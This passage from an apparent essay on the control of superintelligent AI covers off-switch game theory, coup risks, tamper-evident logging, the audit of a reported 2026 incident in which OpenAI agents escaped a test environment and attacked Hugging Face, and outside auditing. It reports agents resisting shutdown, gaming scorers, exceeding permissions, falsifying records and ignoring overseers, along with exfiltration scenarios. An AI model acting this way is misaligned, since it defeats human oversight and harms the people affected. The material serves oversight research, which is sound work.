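| Act without asking | 0 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 6 | 10 |
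| Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time | 2.4 | 7 |

With these payoffs and this human, the machine does better by acting alone once it is more than about 78% confident that the plan is good. A machine that is wrongly confident does the same calculation, so it also ignores the human when people would most need the switch.

A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off button. A superintelligence might see most adults as we see that toddler. It would probably become very good at predicting what people want and would notice how often they make mistakes, and both would give it less reason to defer to them.

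Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the plan. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

The uncertainty must also be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine is uncertain only about whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it studies that question and resists any attempt to stop it from drugging people.

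A human and a machine with the same aims may do better if the machine sometimes bypasses the off switch, even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an AI assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

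If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, and the average result is +1. But the assistant can run old code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly. If it does this and asks only about new code, the average rises to +1.75.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. This is a serious limitation, because a superintelligence might know nearly everything its overseers know. Giving the human more information can even make the AI defer less. The off-switch game therefore supports building machines that are unsure about what people want, but it doesn't show that a much better-informed machine would keep deferring.

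### What a stop needs outside the model

Even a cooperative system can be hard to stop. *Un-unpluggability* attributes this difficulty to the system's relationship with society, so the same model could be easy to switch off in a laboratory but almost impossible to switch off after running a country's electricity grid for ten years.

Somebody must have the authority to order a stop and be willing to use it. Boards and laws can assign that authority in advance, but a company may be unwilling to shut down its main product because it would lose the revenue. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies have found reasons to dismiss each warning sign.

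The person with authority must also find out in time. If an agent issues 1,000 commands a minute and a warning takes half an hour to reach her, the agent will have issued 30,000 commands before she hears of the problem. The concern is already practical, since in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the internet, as Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. A circuit breaker, which halts a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit, would save time. But it works only for dangers somebody thought to measure, and a superintelligence might know the limits and stay just inside them.

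To stop a superintelligent AI, people must also control all the hardware it runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that by the time operators noticed an escape, the system might have copies on stolen computers or in a hostile state's data centre. A company that then cut the power to its own building would stop only one copy. Agents that create other agents cause a similar problem without any escape. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that limited tests of individual agents don't guarantee that people can correct the whole system. For example, 50 agents might all stop when told to, while a helper that one of them started never receives the instruction and keeps working.

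Finally, people must be able to manage without the system. If a superintelligence has been balancing the grid for years and the engineers who used to do it have retired, switching it off could cause a blackout that kills people in hospitals. Operators would hesitate to do it, even if the system did nothing to resist. They could guard against this by keeping a simpler backup and regularly running the grid on it, but that would be expensive, and a competitor without a backup would have lower costs.

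Several of these conditions don't yet exist for the industry as a whole. In a statement reproduced in the newsletter Import AI, signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They presumably don't have these tools yet, since they are asking for an effort to develop them.

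### An army that never refuses

If engineers solved all of this and built a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction and stopped whenever its commander told it to, it would be very useful for staging a coup.

Rulers have always needed other people. A general can't storm a parliament alone, and a president who cancels an election needs officials to carry out the order. Some of them may refuse, and fear of that limits what leaders attempt. The summary of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, notes that even dictators rely on others to keep power. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

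Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. It could also seem to serve everybody while secretly working for whoever had tampered with its training. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

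Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

These checks would help to varying degrees. Rules do little if the person enforcing them is the one breaking them. Audits for secret loyalties face the same difficulties as other searches for hidden flaws. For example, the AuditBench agent rarely discovered by chatting with one model that it favoured Anthropic's researchers, and a competent plotter would hide a loyalty better. Buying from several suppliers seems more robust, because a plotter would have to corrupt several companies' systems. Sharing access breaks up a monopoly but gives dangerous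 abilities to more people.

The system itself could also refuse illegal orders, but this is hard to reconcile with corrigibility. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, argues in an interview with Wilbin that the only safe design defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be. He thinks any larger values would become distorted as the system improved itself and would lead to a violent takeover. A system built this way would not refuse if its operators ordered it to help with a coup. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. It describes building a corrigible agent that also keeps to ethical limits against misuse as an unsolved problem.

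Part of the conflict goes away if refusing an order is separate from resisting correction. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can still hand over his rifle when his officer asks. Similarly, a system could decline to help with a coup and still let people switch it off. But a commander who can retrain the system could train the refusal out of it.

It may therefore be better to divide the powers. Any one of several independent bodies could stop the system, but retraining it or giving it new kinds of work would require most of them to agree. Any one body could then shut down something people depend on, and urgent repairs might have to wait for a vote. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a system that could otherwise replace an army.

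People who used AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

### Is control possible at all?

Some researchers think engineers can build control into the system. The off-switch game is one reason for this view, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends that game to agents that learn from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. If the system became able to reach its own switch, it would shut itself down, which would alert the developers to a dangerous ability. Soares and colleagues had worried that such a system would manipulate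 people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think they can prevent this.

Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter life. Carissa Cullen and others have trained such agents to collect coins in small grid games. In one example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. The trained agent chooses each length about half the time and collects as many coins as it can in that length. Thorstad objects that it would still choose the shorter game about half the time even if the longer one offered a thousand times as many coins. He calls the lost performance a safety tax. Many people would gladly accept that loss in a superintelligence, but a company under pressure from competitors might not. Success in a grid game is also very far from success with a system that understands its own training.

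The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will keep getting more capable but distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. They would limit power rather than rely on making the system's aims safe. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

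They also expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips quickly stole them, it would be redesigned immediately. They think careless companies often lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

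This is a good description of how people control most technology, but it depends on AI remaining roughly comparable to people who have AI help. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction, but only a clear and lasting AI lead over the best human teams would refute it. If the second is wrong, a system could get past many of the institutional checks by persuading the people who run them. A superintelligence as Bostrom defined it would outperform people at both, so Narayanan and Kapoor are largely denying that such a system will exist. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also leave out military AI, which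 matters a great deal for coups.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no available form of control would be enough. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes their book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Their argument doesn't depend on the containment theorem. They think training will give a system unintended goals, that the system will hide them until it can't be stopped, and that people won't get a second attempt. Import AI (2025) summarises a related argument by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who expects advanced AI to absorb power from people rather than grant it to them, even if it doesn't kill them.

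Their certainty seems excessive. Each step of their argument is plausible, but Thorstad's objections apply to the claim that wrong goals would lead to resistance, and nobody has observed the kind of system the book describes. But a ban doesn't require certainty. People refuse to board a plane at much lower odds of a crash, and Raemon likewise thinks someone could lack the book's confidence and still find it reckless to build a superintelligence now.

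The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* takes this more moderate position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release in October 2025 and listed Steve Bannon among the signatories. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. Someone who believes engineers will eventually solve the control problem could sign it, since the ban could be lifted after they do.

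A ban would also need an enforcer, who would gain a lot of power over computing. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation partly for this reason, and would rather spread AI widely so that nobody dominates it. They concede that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) is meant to avoid both outcomes. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would develop superintelligence gradually, over perhaps a decade. No single project would be in charge, but each government would have to let outsiders check what its companies were building.

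## Can its actions be reconstructed afterwards?

Shutting a system down may stop the damage, but it doesn't explain what caused it. Suppose a company's AI agents pay a supplier £4,000 for an invoice of £400. An investigator would need a complete record of what the agents did. She would also have to link each act to a particular agent, and that agent to the person who put it to work. Finally, she would need a way to test what caused the error, ideally by replaying the events with one changed to see whether the wrong payment still goes out.

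### A log that shows tampering

Anyone who controls an ordinary log file can edit it without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect edits, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

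Each entry in the log contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a log of the wrong payment, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Action | Fingerprint of the entry before | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads an invoice for £400 | none | 5d2a |
| 2 | Agent A asks agent B to pay £4,000 | 5d2a | c91f |
| 3 | Agent B pays £4,000 | c91f | 07be |

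As soon as the software writes entry 3, it sends the last fingerprint, 07be, to an outside auditor.

Suppose a manager tries to hide the mistake by changing the invoice in entry 1 to £4,000. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes, say, e340, which doesn't match the 5d2a in entry 2. He can write e340 into entry 2, but that changes the fingerprint of entry 2, so he has to alter entry 3 too. The log then no longer ends in 07be, and the auditor can see that somebody has changed it.

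If the company had kept the fingerprint 07be only on its own computer, the manager could have replaced it too. Entries written since the last fingerprint went out are also unprotected, so a company that sends one every hour leaves up to an hour of records open to editing.

The log proves that nobody has changed these three entries since the auditor received 07be. But entry 1 could already have been false when the software wrote it, if agent A misread the invoice or lied about it. The record could also be incomplete, because all the fingerprints would still match if agent B had made a second payment and never logged it. With a superintelligence, these gaps would matter more than later editing. Software that the agent can't influence should therefore write the entries, using evidence such as the bank's own payment records.

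To check one entry in a long chain, an auditor has to recalculate every fingerprint after it. Large logs avoid this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one is left. An auditor who holds that final fingerprint can check any entry with one extra fingerprint for each round of pairing. Certificate Transparency, a public system of logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses this method for billions of certificates.

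*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the method to AI agents with a program called PunkGo, which records what agents do on a person's own computer. PunkGo typically processed an action in less than 1.3 milliseconds. Proving that one entry belonged to a log of 10,000 took 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each. Both figures are small enough that overhead is hardly an objection.

PunkGo's guarantees hold against agents with ordinary permissions, but someone with full administrator rights could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild all the fingerprints. Zhang leaves that threat to future work, which would use protected hardware and fingerprints stored elsewhere. Since a superintelligence might well obtain administrator rights, storing fingerprints elsewhere seems essential.

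### From an act to a person

Agents can also sign their entries. Each agent holds a secret key, and only somebody with that key can produce its signature, so agent B could show that the request for £4,000 came from agent A. But a signature only shows which key was used. If fifty agents share one key, the signature can't show which of them made the entry, and an agent that steals another's key can sign entries as that agent.

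To link the agent to a person, investigators also need a record of who started it and what that person allowed it to do. If the agent started helpers, the record must also show which permissions it passed on to them. Otherwise an investigator could know what agent B did but not who was responsible for limiting its payments.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents to see how clearly they described the controls on those agents. Thirty-seven clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 were clear about where somebody could step in before an action took effect, and only 4 about whether the checker was independent of the agent. Two clearly covered recovery from a mistake, and one covered how people could challenge an action. The sample isn't representative because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical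 detail, though that should, if anything, make these controls easier to find. Companies may also have controls they don't publish.

Shi and DiFranzo follow Bovens in treating a log as possible evidence for a forum, not as accountability in itself. In their example, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a perfect record of the cancellation, but the passenger doesn't know that an agent was involved or which entry to ask about.

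### Testing causes by replay

A signed record of the wrong payment would show that agent A's request came before agent B's payment. To find out whether the request caused the payment, an investigator could rerun the events without the request.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine a tamper-evident log with this kind of replay. Every message carries its author's signature and names the earlier messages that prompted it. The system looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal or change would have prevented the harm, then reruns the events to confirm it. It gives each author a degree of responsibility,

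ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of messages in that set and |W| is the number of other messages that must stay fixed for the change to work. If removing one command would have prevented an accident, and nothing else had to stay fixed, its author gets 1. If two robots each received a command that was enough to cause the accident, both commands would have to go, and each author gets 1/2. An author can also be responsible for an omission, such as never sending a required order to halt.

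The replay can identify an innocent agent as a cause. For example, a malicious agent might give a dangerous order only after a colleague sends a routine message. The accident would not have happened without that message, so the colleague is a cause even though it did nothing wrong. Du and Chen therefore check separately whether each agent broke a duty registered beforehand. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, the innocent agent was always a cause, but the system never found it culpable.

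Du and Chen also tested accidents for which nobody was responsible. Audita blamed no one in 300 of these, while ordinary AI judges named a culprit every time, even though they were allowed to answer "none". When the researchers forged entries, verdicts based on the signed log didn't change, but the same forgeries in an unsigned copy got an innocent party blamed in all 450 trials. Deleting entries made the verdicts less certain but didn't clear the guilty.

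In tests on groups of AI agents solving maths problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge. That comparison favours Audita somewhat, because Du and Chen score every method against the definition of responsibility that Audita calculates. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the AI judges. Most of Audita's benefit therefore seems to depend on rerunning the logs.

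To replay events exactly, investigators need the same model weights, software and random settings, and must run one request at a time. Otherwise they can only repeat the events many times and estimate how often the harm recurs. The calculation time also doubles with each additional candidate cause. Eight candidates take about a second, so thirty would take about seven weeks. Investigators also can't return the outside world to its earlier state, including any people the agents dealt with.

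The system cannot detect messages sent outside the log. When 31% of the coordination was moved there, the verdicts left out some of the responsibility but did not shift it to innocent agents. Du and Chen also prove that as long as agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on the record can catch every harmful wrong answer without also condemning agents that followed the rules. To avoid this trade-off, the auditor would have to know whether the answers were right, which people often couldn't judge in a superintelligence's work.

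### Auditors that repeat what they read

Many investigations would start from reports that the agents wrote themselves. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, from raw materials to the shop. In each faulty run, he introduced a defect at one of the first five steps. Every agent filed a report, which could include the step it suspected. A separate AI auditor then read the reports and tried to identify where the defect had entered.

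When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, none of them suspected the right step in about 60% of the runs that Arslan analysed. In those runs, the auditor found the step 4.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When it was given the original documents from those runs, it found the step 60.3% of the time. Before that, it had mostly been choosing among the agents' suspicions without checking them.

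Arslan then deleted the clause naming the suspected step from each report and left the agents' observations unchanged. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. But in runs where an agent had suspected the right step, the deletion reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. On these figures, hiding the agents' conclusions raises overall accuracy if more than about 26% of them are wrong.

The auditor made no accusations in 7,996 faultless runs where every agent stayed silent. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. An agent trying to shift blame might therefore only need to make the first accusation.

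Arslan set out to test whether shared responsibility makes agents less likely to report faults, and found no support for that. The result about deleted conclusions came from later exploration, but it held up in follow-up tests that he specified in advance. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the agents' conclusions when those conclusions were wrong. So did an auditor in a simulated software business, where removing correct conclusions did not clearly make the audit worse. These results all come from simulations, but they suggest that letting auditors examine the evidence before they see what the system under investigation has concluded would be an easy precaution.

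### The attack on Hugging Face

The two OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the two models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Both companies and a team of outside investigators took several weeks to work out what the models had done.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and reported that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

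On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Both companies had been investigating the same incident, OpenAI starting from its agents and Hugging Face from the break-in. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21, about a week after the attack ended.

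OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a system alerted staff to unusual activity in a test, but those on call said there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to an internal service. It took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents hadn't recognised the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond faster.

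OpenAI had records of the warning signs but didn't connect them, so better logs alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. It was also hard to tell agents apart in the records, because many shared one credential by design.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. The result was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

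The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions and to the dates OpenAI set, June 26 to July 13. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general terms of the investigation, but METR could state whether important information was missing. METR reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

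About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined.

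The evidence improved considerably between visits. METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more. METR checked who had written a sample of the messages and found that most of the writers were missing from the collection. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search. METR learned only on the third visit, with this larger set, that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records and that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a project stage, was an agent's name.

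To test whether its final collection of records was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its source. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more only to an agent, and could not trace the last one. It concluded that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The test is useful for any investigation because it compares two sets of records instead of relying on the company's assurance that one of them is complete.

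OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR couldn't question it or rerun any of the events. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. METR did speak with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

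### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 transcripts full-time would take one person more than 30 years. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

These analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to understand, and METR could check only some of them. One analyst missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One analyst described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since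 the agent had approval from other agents involved in the attack.

METR didn't catch its analysts lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. It also points out that an investigation like this would have been impossible without AI help in the time available.

A more capable AI analyst would probably make fewer mistakes and write clearer reports. It would also be better at misleading investigators, who would be even less able to check its work. To test it, they could compare its findings with those of another company's model or plant known incidents in copies of the transcripts. But, as with other AI overseers, the two models might share blind spots, and the analyst might recognise the planted incidents.

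Falsified records would become a bigger problem too. The cases METR found were small and obvious. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but it can't rule them out. METR also can't be sure that the collection of messages is intact, because OpenAI copied them on July 20, after agents had gained enough access that they could feasibly have edited or deleted them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents made any important changes. Storing fingerprints of the messages outside OpenAI every hour would have made it possible to check all but the latest ones much more reliably.

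Investigators might also have no readable explanation for any of a superintelligence's actions, even if they had a complete list of them. METR worked out why agents joined the attack largely from their written reasoning, but such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing (see the section on testing).

By contrast, the short visits, narrow scope and redactions had nothing to do with how capable the agents were. A longer investigation with broader powers could have avoided them.

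### How an air accident inquiry differs

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates civil air accidents. It can take custody of the wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, which the Board reads in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer lend it experts, but the Board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions.

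METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation for all of this. OpenAI was generous with data once METR asked, and twice invited the team back, but another company could refuse. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, because an airline can't refuse an investigation of its crash.

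Investigators who work by invitation can also face tighter limits on what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't judge that evidence for themselves. An official investigator would also have to protect trade secrets, but the company under investigation wouldn't have the final say on what to remove.

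Under international rules, air accident inquiries aim to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others, which makes it easier for witnesses to admit mistakes. An AI inquiry could work the same way, leaving courts to decide who should be held responsible for an autonomous act. Investigators would still need to learn of the incident promptly, which depends on reporting duties.

Unlike air-crash investigators, who can't rerun a dead pilot's decisions, AI investigators could rerun a model if somebody had preserved it along with its software and settings. OpenAI had good reason to lock its model away after the attack. A law could require developers to keep a sealed copy that official investigators could run in an isolated laboratory. Even this might be dangerous with a superintelligence, because the investigators would be restarting a system that had already escaped once.

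## What makes an outside audit independent?

A company audit would check an AI developer even when nothing has gone wrong, just as inspectors check airlines that haven't had a crash. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and assessment of its practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, though a few early reviews had made a start.

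### Beyond the model

An auditor who judges a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that built it. Suppose she tests a developer's public chatbot and finds it well behaved. The developer's own engineers may be using a stronger model that has fewer safeguards and is allowed to change the company's code. The developer may also change the chatbot a week later by loosening a filter or connecting it to customers' email. And if the developer stores the model's weights carelessly, a thief can run the model without any of the safeguards she tested. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor has treated one part of the company as if it were the whole.

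They want auditors to examine all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones, as well as its computing hardware and how it makes decisions and handles incidents. The hardware matters because a company that can't account for its chips may be training a model the auditors don't know about.

Outside tests have often come just before a model's public release, which may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model in use inside the company before release could start an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor.

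Auditors also need to know what a system has access to. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can use a web browser to find an online calculator. They recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to give a system new tools or connections. This seems especially sensible for a superintelligence, which might use a new connection in ways its developer hadn't thought of.

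### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It gives an auditor specific steps to challenge. Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents couldn't copy its best model to an outside computer before staff stopped them. The invented safety case below has three steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | An auditor's doubt |
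|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights out would take 200 days | The weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, and a limiter lets out 10 gigabytes a day | Does the limit apply to each agent or to all of them together? |
| A monitor would notice within a day | It caught 48 of 50 staged attempts | Were the staged attempts as subtle as a real one would be? |
| Staff would cut the connection within an hour | The company has a written procedure | Have staff ever dismissed a genuine alert? |

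If the limit applies to each agent separately, 1,000 agents together could send out the weights in about five hours. The monitor might detect this too late, even if it worked as described. The other doubts are realistic too. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and decided not to stop the test. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

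Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring than the public one on an important point. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been true, but its readers couldn't have known how close the figure was to two.

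### What each kind of access is good for

An auditor with only the public interface can show that a fault exists but can't say much about the faults she didn't find. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly through this kind of interface, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to measure the limits of its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident answer would require more time and information from Anthropic.

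Internal documents fill some of the gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor with such material can judge whether the company's argument is coherent, but still has to trust that the company has described its evidence correctly.

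Auditors who have the model's weights can retrain it, which is how the team in the sandbagging game exposed Cedar. Training records might show whether a model scored well on a safety test because the developer had trained it on very similar tests. Neither would show whether people at the company follow its written rules, so auditors also have to talk to staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none.

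### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Readers of an audit report need to know how thoroughly the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

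| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | They found no sign in three weeks that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules |
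| AAL-3 | Years | All weights and training data, and any decision or member of staff | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records across the hardware and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, so they can catch glaring gaps but not deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR (2025), a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at this level. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-2 auditors could detect sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results, but they could still miss a secret training run.

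AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would check the same company. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

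Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing, so cost is a poor excuse for staying at the lower levels, though feasibility is a better one. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

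Even AAL-4 is mainly a defence against a dishonest company. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, so an investigator could question them and read their emails. If a superintelligence behaved differently under test of its own accord, everyone at the company might be honest and unaware of it. Records kept by the hardware could still reveal computing work that neither the staff nor the auditors had known about, but they wouldn't reveal the system's goals.

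### Enron and Arthur Andersen

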